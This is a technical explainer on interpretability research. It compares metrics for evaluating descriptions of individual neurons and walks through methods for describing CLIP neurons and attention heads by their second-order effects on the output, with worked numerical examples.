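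AUC is the probability that an image that activates the neuron has a higher concept score than an image that doesn't activate it. Inverse AUC, which LINE's evaluation uses, is the probability that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than an image without the concept does. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold on the concept score varies.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with a neuron that responds to pets. The probing set has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. The last two columns below are additions to their example, calculated from the formulas with the neuron's value set to 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise.

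| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined | undefined |

"Animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision, because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because all six pictures show an animal, so the description predicts the same value for each.

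### Removing and adding labels

The two sanity tests generalize this example. Both start with a concept that fits the neuron well. The Missing Labels test sets a random half of the concept's positive labels to zero, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test gives positive labels to random other images until the number of positive labels doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. Both changes make the description worse, so a sound metric should give a lower score each time.

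Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including the output layer of a ViT-B/16, a hidden layer of a ResNet-50, concept detectors trained on top of CLIP's image encoder, and two language models. They also simulated ideal neurons that match a concept exactly. A metric passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons in both tests, real and simulated. The table gives the average share of real neurons whose score dropped.

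| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
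| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |

Of the 18 metrics tested, only the first five passed. Precision's 45.7% is about what chance would give, because removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, lowering it slightly for some neurons and raising it slightly for others.

In the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, some results were weaker than the averages. Removing half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of the neurons, and AUPRC for 84%. Correlation and cosine similarity fell for more than 97% of neurons in every setting.

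### Why rare concepts cause trouble

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 on the 50 images of one class and 0 on all the others. The scores then follow directly from the definitions:

| Metric | Correct labels | 25 labels removed | 50 wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
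| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |

MAD hardly changes when 25 labels are missing. The 25 images that lost their label still activate the neuron, but they are averaged with 49,950 images that do not, so the unlabeled group's average rises from 0 to only 0.0005. AUC hardly changes when 50 wrong labels are added, because they affect only 50 of the 49,950 inactive images. If the neuron were active on a tenth of all images, doubling the labels would lower AUC to 0.94, a noticeable drop. Extra labels do not change recall, however common the concept is.

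The choice of sample can also make a good metric unreliable. In work on language models, researchers often compute correlation on a mixture of the most activating inputs and random ones. This version failed the Extra Labels test, where its score dropped for only 60% of neurons, because oversampling the most activating inputs makes correlation behave more like recall.

Mistakes in real descriptions tend to involve related concepts. Calling a beagle neuron "dog", for example, wrongly adds the labels of other dogs. So Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on the ViT-B/16 with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Some results changed a lot (AUC dropped for 52% of neurons when the labels were too broad, compared with 17% when the added labels were random), but no metric crossed the 90% threshold in either direction.

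### Neurons whose meaning is known

A metric whose scores change when labels get worse might still rank descriptions badly. As a second check, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct description is known, mostly in output layers. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept, then used AUPRC again, this time to measure how highly the correct pairings ranked. AUPRC is 1 if every correct pairing outranks every wrong one, and near 0 for a random ranking.

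Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, AUPRC 0.841, and F1 and IoU 0.814 each. MAD scored 0.695 and recall 0.672. This test separates the metrics less sharply than the first. Precision, which failed the Missing Labels test, scored 0.804, almost as high as F1.

Recall's score depends heavily on the list of candidates. With ImageNet's 1,000 class names as candidates for the ViT-B/16's 1,000 output neurons, and the dataset's own labels, recall, precision and IoU all scored 0.999. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, with a unit for each. Recall fell to 0.08 and MAD to 0.19, while correlation still scored 0.94. A metric's preference for broad descriptions does no harm when no candidate is a broader version of another, so the usual test for description methods, naming output neurons from a list of class names, can't reveal it.

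Cosine similarity did well here, but it is too sensitive to constant shifts in activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of some bird-feature detectors, the cosine similarity score dropped from about 0.9 to below 0.05, while the other metrics didn't change. Because the next layer's biases can absorb such a shift, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead.

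### Ratings of top images

The most common way to test a description is to show people the images that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits. If raters judge each image separately, the score is the share of activating images that show the concept, which is recall. Many studies, including CLIP-Dissect, ask for one rating of the whole set, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider a vaguer version of the same question. If the images all show beagles, a rater might still give "animal" a low score because it seems too general, but raters can't tell whether the neuron responds to other animals because they aren't shown any.

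Researchers use this test because it is cheap. Recall needs labels only for the few images that activate the neuron, whereas correlation needs them for the whole dataset. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three raters label every ImageNet validation image for a single description would cost about $600.

Rater errors make the problem worse. The crowd workers in that study were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, raters would correctly report it in about 44 images and wrongly report it in about 6,500.

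To reduce the number of labels needed, the study sampled image $i$ with a probability roughly proportional to $|\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i|$, where $\tilde a_i$ is the neuron's standardised activation and $\tilde c_i$ is a standardised estimate of the concept label from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. It then weighted each sampled image to correct for the uneven sampling, a step that the mixture of top and random inputs omits. To handle rating errors, it used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With 90 images and two raters per image, evaluating a description cost 72 cents.

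Oikarinen and colleagues spent $720 evaluating five descriptions per neuron for 100 random neurons from each of two ImageNet models. One set came from the last MLP of a ViT-B/16, read at the class token, so its results are evidence about MLP neurons, not entries of the final vector. The study included CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD, along with MAIA, a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron, and Linear Explanations, which fits concepts to the neuron's whole range of activations. Linear Explanations can combine several concepts, but here it was limited to one. The table shows the average correlations for the ViT-B/16 neurons.

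| Method | Human labels, same prior for every image | Human labels, SigLIP as prior | SigLIP labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.185 |
| MAIA | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.150 |
| INVERT | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| DnD | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.105 |

All of these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.24 means the description accounts for about 6% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Rater errors explain some of this, and one concept may not be enough to describe a polysemantic neuron. But Linear Explanations still reached only 0.35 with SigLIP's labels and an average of nearly two concepts per neuron.

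The two methods built on large language models, MAIA and DnD, did worse than simply picking a word with CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and colleagues think these methods describe the top images too specifically and so miss weaker activations. They also think the quality of these methods' descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron.

The study's setup may have favored the winner, Linear Explanations. This method chose its concepts with SigLIP's help, and SigLIP also supplied one of the priors. It still comes first without that prior, but by a smaller margin. The study also used the same validation images to produce most of the descriptions and to test them, although the NeuronEval paper says the two sets should be separate. This overlap probably helps a method that fits all the activations more than one that looks only at the top images.

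### Tests on generated images

*CoSy*, the benchmark behind LINE's AUC scores, uses no human raters. A text-to-image model generates images from the description, the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photos, and a metric compares the neuron's activations on the two groups. The metrics are inverse AUC and a version of MAD divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

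The benchmark distinguishes correct descriptions from unrelated ones. For 50 output neurons of a ViT-B/16, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.99, while random class names had 0.49. The networks also responded similarly to generated images and real photos of the same class, though slightly more strongly to the generated ones. But random class names are easy to reject, and in practice an evaluator has to choose between descriptions that are all partly right.

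Using generated images makes the concept labels incomplete. An image is labeled as showing the concept only if the generator drew it for that prompt, and the control photos are labeled as not showing it, although some of them do. The evaluator therefore has to use a metric that is insensitive to missing labels, and such a metric fails the Missing Labels test. Suppose a neuron responds to all cats. Images of "black cat" will activate it as reliably as images of "cat", so both descriptions will score close to 1.

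The same bias affects scores for polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to cars and boats, the description "boat" is too narrow, but it will still score high because generated images of boats activate the neuron. The test doesn't show that the description omits cars.

Ji and colleagues' activation rate, the share of generated images that activate the unit, is equivalent to precision. It can expose a wrong hypothesis, as it did with "small round beards", but it doesn't favor "dog" over "short dense coat" if both sets of images activate the unit. This may partly explain why their method tends to produce specific labels.

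MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes two kinds of evaluation for MAIA. One uses synthetic neurons with built-in behaviour, so the right answer is known. The other tests how well a description predicts a real neuron's behaviour on new data. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the second closely related to MAD on generated images, with the same bias towards narrow descriptions. MAIA came third on the ViT-B/16 neurons in the crowdsourced study, where narrow descriptions lose points.

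The choice of metric may well change which method looks best. On a ViT-B/16, *CoSy* gave INVERT an average AUC of 0.89 and CLIP-Dissect 0.78. In the crowdsourced study, CLIP-Dissect was ahead, with correlations of 0.186 and 0.121. The two studies looked at different units and used different word lists, so the metric isn't the only possible cause of the different rankings. But INVERT picks its labels by maximising inverse AUC, and *CoSy* warns that this could favour INVERT.

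A description can also score low on generated images because the generator depicts it poorly. MILAN's average AUC on the same model was 0.53, hardly better than guessing, but its descriptions included phrases like "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into images.

Generated images are still useful for measuring precision, which can be combined with recall on real images to get F1. Another option is to label every real image with a model such as SigLIP and compute the correlation between those labels and the neuron's activations. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports this correlation alongside two scores on generated images, and notes that a high mean activation does not measure specificity, since a neuron may respond strongly to many prompts. SigLIP's labels contain errors, but in the crowdsourced study the five methods ranked in the same order on the ViT-B/16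 neurons with SigLIP's labels as with human judgments.

### What a good score leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues present their two sanity tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passed both tests but still failed when a constant was added. The neurons with known meanings are also a limited guide, because most are in output layers and hidden neurons may behave differently.

Even a good metric gives a score for only one set of images. Oikarinen and colleagues mention that some neurons in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset but seemed to do something else on another. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses the statistical part of this problem, the error from using a limited sample of images. It derives bounds for metrics that treat the neuron as on or off. It relies on experiments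 for correlation, MAD and other metrics that use the neuron's actual values, because a formula is hard to derive for them.

The larger gap is that NeuronEval covers only input-based descriptions. In the made-up tiger example, the description "fence" could have a correlation of 1 with the fence neuron, while "big cat", the correct output-based description, would score badly. Oikarinen and colleagues think evaluating output-based descriptions may need different methods.

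## Describing a CLIP neuron by what it adds to the output

To describe a neuron by its output, we need to know the direction in which it moves the image's representation. A neuron can affect the output through many paths, and the direction depends on which paths we count.

The shortest route from the neuron to the output gives the direct effect, $P\,a_{n,0}\,w_n$, where token 0 is the class token. In CLIP this term is nearly the same for every image, so it hardly helps distinguish one image from another. The indirect effect covers every route, including any self-repair. In 2024 Gandelsman and colleagues proposed an intermediate measure, the second-order effect, which follows the neuron's contribution through exactly one later attention layer. This method builds on their earlier work on attention heads.

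### Labelling attention heads with TextSpan

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, 16 per layer in ViT-L. Each head adds its own vector to the class token, so the attention part of the image vector is a sum over heads. In the 2023 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct effects of more and more attention layers, starting from the first. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four. They then described the heads in those four layers with an algorithm called TextSpan:

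1. Run many images through the network and record the head's contribution to each image vector.
2. Take the dot product of every candidate text with every contribution, and pick the text whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove that text's direction from all the contributions and all the candidates.
4. Repeat until there are enough texts.

Step 2 selects for variation because a text that fits the head's output equally well on every image doesn't help explain how the head distinguishes images. Step 3 prevents the algorithm from choosing the same direction again with a different text description.

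Some heads in ViT-L got lists of texts with an obvious theme, such as counting ("Image with six subjects"), letters of the alphabet, colours or places, while others got lists with no theme. As a check, the team replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 texts and mean-ablated everything else. This lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.3% to 72.8%.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because each head in this model can write in only 64 independent directions and TextSpan first projects the candidate texts into the head's output space. Sixty texts therefore cover nearly all of that space, whatever their content. Comparing sets of candidates is more informative. At every size from 10 to 60 texts, TextSpan gave higher accuracy when it chose from descriptions written by ChatGPT than when it chose from the same number of common words or random vectors.

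*From Weights to Concepts* labels heads without using their activations, and some of its labels are similar to TextSpan's. It splits each head's weight matrix into separate output directions and matches each one with a few concepts. For head 7 in layer 22, TextSpan's list includes winter, spring, autumn and summer, and the strongest direction in the weights matches "late december" and "winterwear". For head 4 in layer 20, TextSpan found "Image with a pair of subjects", and the weights gave "two girls" and "comedy duos". These are selected examples, but the two methods could easily have disagreed.

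Editing the model provides further evidence. The Waterbirds dataset pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, and CLIP often relies on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues used the TextSpan lists to pick out the heads associated with location, then mean-ablated their direct effects. This raised ViT-L's accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five trials, so part of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the right heads.

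### Following a neuron through later attention

The second-order effect starts from the vector $a_{n,i}(I)\,w_n$ that neuron $n$ adds to each token $i$ of image $I$. Later attention layers can then process this vector.

A later head $h$ has attention weights $\alpha^h_i(I)$, which add up to one and determine how much the class token takes from each token. It also has a fixed value-output matrix $W^h$, which determines what it does with the information it takes. It adds $\sum_i \alpha^h_i(I)\, W^h z_i$ to the class token, where $z_i$ is the running sum at token $i$. If we hold the attention weights at their values for this image, the output is linear in $z_i$. The neuron's share of it is what we get by putting $a_{n,i}(I)\,w_n$ in place of $z_i$. Applying the projection $P$ into the shared space and adding up all the heads in all later layers gives

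$\phi_n(I)=\displaystyle\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_i \alpha^h_i(I)\,a_{n,i}(I)\Big)\,P\,W^h w_n$

The term in brackets is a single number, the average of the neuron's activation over the tokens, weighted by the head's attention. It changes with the image, while the vector $P\,W^h w_n$ depends only on the network's weights. Even a strong activation on a patch adds nothing through a head that gives that patch no attention.

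Suppose an image has two tokens and the shared space has two dimensions. The neuron's activations are 0 on the first token and 2 on the second. Head A has attention weights 0.3 and 0.7, and its fixed vector is (1, −0.5). The bracket is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the neuron adds (1.4, −0.7) through this head. Head B has attention weights 0.9 and 0.1 and the fixed vector (0.2, 1), so the neuron adds (0.04, 0.2) through it. The table compares this image with one on which the neuron is active on the first token.

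| Activations | Through head A | Through head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (1.4, −0.7) | (0.04, 0.2) | (1.44, −0.5) |
| (2, 0) | (0.6, −0.3) | (0.36, 1.8) | (0.96, 1.5) |

The neuron's contribution through any one head always lies along the same line, but the totals across heads point about 77 degrees apart. So the formula does not guarantee that a neuron has a single direction. It will have one if one head dominates, if the heads' vectors are similar, or if the bracketed terms for different heads rise and fall together. Whether any of these conditions holds in CLIP has to be measured.

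Layer normalisation complicates the formula, since it acts on the tokens before each attention layer and again before the final projection. It can be written as

$\mathrm{LN}(x)=A\odot x+B,\qquad A=\dfrac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad B=\beta-\mu A$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the token's mean and standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $A'$ and $B'$ for the normalisation before the attention layer, the fixed vector becomes

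$P\Big(A\odot W^h\big(A'\odot w_n + B'/c'\big) + B/c\Big)$

The constants $B'$ and $B$ don't belong to any particular neuron, so Gandelsman and colleagues divide them equally among the $c'$ and $c$ neurons that could have contributed. This equal split is a convention, and it makes little difference to their experiments because most of these terms are the same for every image and cancel when they subtract an average. The standard deviation varies from token to token, but it only rescales the neuron's own term. *From Weights to Concepts* subtracts the mean from the weights in advance, so no head can write in the direction that normalisation would remove, and the mean doesn't need to be divided up.

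### What the effects look like in ViT-B-32

Most of the experiments use OpenAI's ViT-B-32, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11. Gandelsman and colleagues computed averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images and measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation set.

In the first experiment, replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages reduced accuracy most for layers 8, 9 and 10, which are just before or among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Layer 11 is the last, so its neurons have no second-order effect.

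This experiment shows which layers matter, but it doesn't test individual neurons. The effects add up, so averaging all 3,072 of them is the same as averaging everything the MLP layer sends through later attention, and a random rotation of the neurons would give the same result.

The next experiment treats each neuron separately. The team kept a neuron's effect on images where it was large and replaced it with its average on all the others. Accuracy hardly changed. When they did the reverse, replacing the effect with its average only on the 100 images where it was largest, accuracy dropped significantly. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. If every neuron in the layer mattered on exactly 2%, a typical image would depend on about 60 of them.

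This somewhat supports methods that describe neurons by their top images, because it suggests that weak responses matter less than one might expect. But 2% of ImageNet's validation set is 1,000 images, and those methods look at only 15 to 100. Ranking images by the neuron's effect can also give a different order from ranking them by its activation.

Then they tested whether each neuron has a single direction. They took the images on which the neuron's effect was largest and computed the first principal component $r_n$, the direction that captures the most variation. They replaced the neuron's effect on every image with

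$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n$

where $b_n$ is the average effect and $x_n(I)$ is the size of the actual effect along $r_n$. Doing this for all the neurons in a layer at once cost almost no accuracy, whichever layer they chose. A neuron in layer 9 has two later attention layers of 12 heads each, and so 24 fixed vectors that could have pulled its effect in different directions.

The experiments gave the same pattern on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. In a larger model, ViT-L-14, the biggest drop from averaging a single layer's neurons was smaller, and the drops were spread over more layers. The neurons' effects were still sparse and close to one direction per neuron.

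### Second-order and indirect effects in layer 9

Gandelsman and colleagues compared the second-order effects with the indirect effects in layer 9 of ViT-B-32. The intact model classifies roughly 63% of the images correctly.

| Effect | Accuracy after averaging all neurons in the layer | Variance explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

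They attribute the smaller drop for the indirect effect to self-repair. That is plausible, but the two operations differ in other ways too. They remove a second-order effect by replacing a term in the final image vector with its average, so later layers cannot compensate for the change. This edit might create an image vector that the network would never produce by itself, which could cause some of the extra errors. The indirect effect also includes routes that the second-order effect leaves out, such as those through later MLPs, and these may counteract the route through attention. The 22.7-point gap is therefore consistent with self-repair, but we can't tell from it how much self-repair occurs.

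The difference in explained variance is a good practical reason to describe neurons by their second-order effect. If one direction captures only 11% of the variance, a description of that direction leaves out most of what the neuron does. At 48%, the description can cover much more. It still leaves out more than half the variance, yet discarding that part barely lowers ImageNet accuracy. Perhaps the missing part rarely changes which class scores highest, or the errors of thousands of neurons partly cancel. In either case, high ImageNet accuracy is weak evidence that an approximation is faithful.

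### Turning a direction into words

Because $r_n$ lies in the shared space, we can look for texts that add up to it:

$r_n\approx\displaystyle\sum_j \gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$

with only $m$ of the coefficients $\gamma_j$ different from zero. Gandelsman and colleagues find them by orthogonal matching pursuit, an old algorithm from signal processing. It picks the text whose vector best matches $r_n$, in either the positive or the negative direction. It fits a coefficient and subtracts the result from $r_n$, which leaves a residual. Then it picks the text that best matches the residual, refits the coefficients of all the texts chosen so far, and computes a new residual. It stops after $m$ texts.

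This method needs a model whose output can be compared with text. For other vision models, *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's space, so that the activations for an image land near the CLIP embeddings of both the image and the label the model predicted. It then describes each unit by the concepts nearest to it in that space. The map reflects which activations are associated with which predictions, whereas the second-order method calculates the neuron's contribution along a specific path through the model.

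Gandelsman and colleagues tried three sets of candidate texts for CLIP's neurons: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 image descriptions. They got the descriptions by asking ChatGPT to list 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class without naming the class. The table gives the first four texts for five neurons in layer 9, with the descriptions shortened. A minus sign marks a negative coefficient.

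| Neuron | Common words | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes; person in extreme weather; −bucket on a construction site; holiday service |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | lime garnish; candies in glass containers; −lifeboat equipment; melting popsicle |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | stretch limousine; pinstriped suit; celebrity caricature; Bullmastiff's neck folds |
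| 600 | tents, svalbard, miles, −mountainous | wiry, weather-resistant coat; sleeping bag; camper towing bicycles; Border Terrier jumping |
| 2002 | −genres, governance, gravel, conserve | sustainable living; train yard; −snow-covered rooftops; rescue equipment |

Neurons 4 and 2137 seem to have reasonably clear themes, winter weather for the first and cold drinks and sweets for the second. For neuron 2914, both columns include cars, but only the words include a boat and only the descriptions include a dog. Neuron 2002 is hard to interpret from either column.

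A text can have a negative coefficient even when the neuron pushes images towards it. Suppose a neuron has the made-up direction $r=(1,2)$, and the candidate texts are "tent" at (0.6, 0.8) and "mountain" at (1, 0). The algorithm picks "tent" first because it matches best, and after the second step it has $r = 2.5\times\text{tent} - 0.5\times\text{mountain}$. The coefficient of "mountain" is negative because "tent" already overlaps with "mountain", and 2.5 times "tent" overshoots. But the dot product of $r$ with "mountain" is +1, so the neuron pushes images towards "mountain". The minus before "mountainous" for neuron 600 could have the same cause. The dot product of a neuron's direction with a concept shows directly whether the neuron pushes towards that concept.

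A second problem is that the signs in neuron 974's two lists disagree. In the word list, "races" is positive and "dolphin" is negative, but in the list of descriptions, a photo of a race is negative and the silhouette of a hammerhead shark is positive. A principal component fits equally well with its sign flipped, so the two lists may come from runs with opposite signs. If so, readers would need to check the neuron's effect on actual images to know whether it pushes the output towards races or sea creatures.

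### What 128 texts per neuron show

To test the texts, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's $r_n$ with the sum of its texts and measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation set. They used 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 texts per neuron. With 128, accuracy was close to the intact model's. Full descriptions gave higher accuracy than single words when there were few texts, but the gap disappeared as the number grew. The descriptions may have had some advantage because they come from the same classes as the test images.

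This shows that a sum of text vectors can replace the neuron's direction, but not that the texts describe the neuron. The shared space of ViT-B-32 has 512 dimensions, so even 128 random directions would on average capture a quarter of the squared length of $r_n$, for a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The algorithm does much better because it can choose the 128 most useful vectors out of tens of thousands and fit their coefficients separately for every neuron. It would find a fairly good approximation even if the vectors meant nothing. The test also keeps the real values of $x_n(I)$ and $b_n$, so the texts don't have to predict when the neuron is active.

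*From Weights to Concepts* offers some direct evidence that good reconstruction and good description don't always go together. It compared three ways of matching concepts to the output directions of attention heads, using a language model to rate the coherence of each set of concepts. Orthogonal matching pursuit restricted to positive coefficients reconstructed the directions well but often chose unrelated concepts, even when it chose only five. Taking the concepts closest to each direction gave coherent sets but poor reconstructions, which hardly improved with more concepts. The paper's own method, COMP, favors candidates that resemble the concepts already chosen. This makes its lists easier to read, but it selects partly for coherence, and a polysemantic neuron ought to have an incoherent list.

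None of the three methods reconstructed all the directions perfectly, even with 50 concepts. Zero-shot accuracy still barely dropped when the reconstructions from COMP replaced the real directions in the last layer, which is another reason not to rely much on accuracy alone.

The 2023 paper used a set of random vectors as a control, and the same control would be useful for neurons. If 128 vectors from a random set of 30,000 restored accuracy nearly as well as 128 words, then using words would have contributed little to the result.

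Readers see only the first four texts, however, so these need a separate test. One could take the four texts chosen for another neuron in the same layer, refit their coefficients to this neuron's direction, and compare the two reconstructions by cosine similarity and accuracy. If the neuron's own four texts did only slightly better, they would not be very specific to this neuron. One could also test whether new images that match a neuron's four texts produce a larger second-order effect than images that match another neuron's. The 2024 paper shows that the ten images with the largest effects fit the texts for selected neurons, but the top 50 include concepts missing from the first four texts.

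Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) show in *Head Pursuit* how such a control can work. They used a version of matching pursuit that handles many inputs at once to find attention heads that specialise in country names in Mistral-7B, a language model. Reversing the sign of the outputs of eight such heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered performance on questions whose answer was a country and harmed performance on other questions less. Doing the same to ten random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer and none of the specialised ones, had no significant impact. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler score harmed both kinds of question equally, which suggests that those heads were important but not specialised, a difference that the random control alone would have missed.

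For CLIP's neurons, the 2024 paper's other evidence comes from using the descriptions to make adversarial images and the neurons to segment photos.

### Pairs of neurons and heads

The formula for $\phi_n$ sums over all the attention heads. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, instead describe each neuron-head pair separately. They study the CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, and a "neuron" here is a channel of the last convolutional layer. In these models a nonlinearity follows every residual addition, so the output is not a sum over layers. But the last convolutional layer feeds into an attention layer that produces the image vector, and the output of that attention layer can be written as a sum over neuron-head pairs. RN50x16 has 3,072 of these neurons and 48 heads, which gives about 147,000 pairs.

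For each pair, Bu and Gandelsman computed the principal direction of the 50 largest contributions among 1,000 images, then replaced each contribution with its component along that direction. They did the same for whole neurons, using one or more directions for each. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | Intact | Pairs, 1 direction | Neurons, 1 direction | Neurons, 2 | Neurons, 3 | Neurons, 4 |
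|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x16 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| RN50x64 | 73.9% | 73.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 73.3% | n/a |

The formula makes each neuron-head pair one-dimensional, although Bu and Gandelsman present this as a finding. A neuron's contribution through one head is a number times a fixed vector, like each head's column in the two-token example, so the pairs had to match the intact model. The informative result is that whole neurons did not match it. In these ResNets, different heads send the same neuron's activity in noticeably different directions, whereas in ViT-B-32 one direction per neuron was enough to keep accuracy.

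The contributions are also concentrated in relatively few pairs. Keeping a fixed 20% of them and averaging the rest reduced accuracy by only about 5%. At 10%, keeping pairs gave almost 38% higher accuracy than keeping whole neurons. The comparison is fair in that both methods keep the same number of pairs, since each neuron is paired with all 48 heads. Choosing pairs individually should do at least as well as choosing them in blocks of 48, but the size of the gap shows that a neuron's importance varies greatly across heads.

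Bu and Gandelsman then used orthogonal matching pursuit to describe the pairs with words from the list of 30,000. With 64 words per pair, the reconstruction was more accurate than with neurons. But each neuron belongs to 48 pairs, so it effectively gets 48 lists totaling over 3,000 words.

The pair of neuron 624 and head 21 shows how inputs and outputs can differ. Neuron 624 contributes most on images of butterflies, and its first words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Through head 21, it contributes most on images of clothing with butterflies on it. But the words for this pair are "butterfly", "roses" (negative) and "grizzlies", none of which refer to clothes, and its direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". The formula allows this because the words describe the fixed vector that the pair adds to the output, while the top images depend on the neuron's activations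 and on where the head attends. The pair may well respond to butterfly clothing and contribute plain "butterfly".

There is little evidence that such subdivisions are common. Bu and Gandelsman chose six neurons at random from 30 that closely matched some English word. They had ChatGPT compare the top images of each neuron and its pairs, then inspected about five pairs per neuron themselves. They found several narrower concepts for every neuron, but the pairs are still polysemantic. Many more pairs than neurons have top images that closely resemble one another, but there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons.

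They used the pairs to label regions of photographs without training. For a class such as "dog", they ranked all pairs by how closely their directions matched the class name. For each of the best pairs, they multiplied a map of where the neuron is active by a map of how strongly each patch pushes the output towards "dog" through the head. They then summed these products to score each location. On the PASCAL Context dataset, the average intersection over union was 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for MaskCLIP, an existing method, on the same ResNet. The best method for CLIP's vision transformers reaches 40.1%.

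The head maps alone scored 24.7% and the neuron maps alone 16.5%. Adding the neuron maps to the head maps raised the score by only 1.5 points. The best result used 20,000 pairs per class, about one in seven of the total, and the score was 20.0% with only the 100 best matches. The method benefits from thousands of pairs that have little to do with the class name, so its score is weak evidence that the closest matches are the right explanation.

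A second application tracks how a dataset changes over time. Bu and Gandelsman used the Stanford Cars dataset, which covers cars from different years. For each concept, they took the five closest pairs and measured their share of the image vector's length. The average correlation between this share and the presence of the concept was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". These are far higher than the correlations for individual hidden neurons in the crowdsourced study. But Bu and Gandelsman reported only two concepts, and they searched for pairs that matched a chosen concept, which is easier than describing what a given neuron does.

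### Routes the formula leaves out

The second-order formula takes the attention weights as given. A head computes these weights by comparing a query vector and a key vector for each pair of tokens, and a neuron can change both vectors. Suppose a neuron marks the patches that contain an animal's face, and later heads attend to those patches because of the mark. The neuron's contribution would then include everything those heads copy from the patches. The formula counts only the neuron's own vector, so it could understate the neuron's effect and produce a misleading description. Gandelsman and colleagues leave this to future work, as does *From Weights to Concepts* for its analysis of heads.

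The formula also leaves out effects between neurons. A neuron in layer 8 may matter mainly because it activates or suppresses others in layers 9 and 10, but the formula counts that effect as part of the later neurons' contributions. Gandelsman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that writes towards "dog" but may stay inactive when another one writes towards "frog". For the ResNets, the analysis covers only the last convolutional layer, so it can't trace how earlier layers produce the activity it describes.

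## Testing neuron descriptions by putting them to use

A correct description of a neuron should enable a task that a wrong description would not. If a neuron writes towards "dog", its activity should help locate the dog in a photo. If it writes towards both "dog" and "elephant", adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might make CLIP answer "dog". In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues tried both tasks with the directions and texts they had derived from second-order effects in ViT-B-32.

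### Finding an object with 200 neurons

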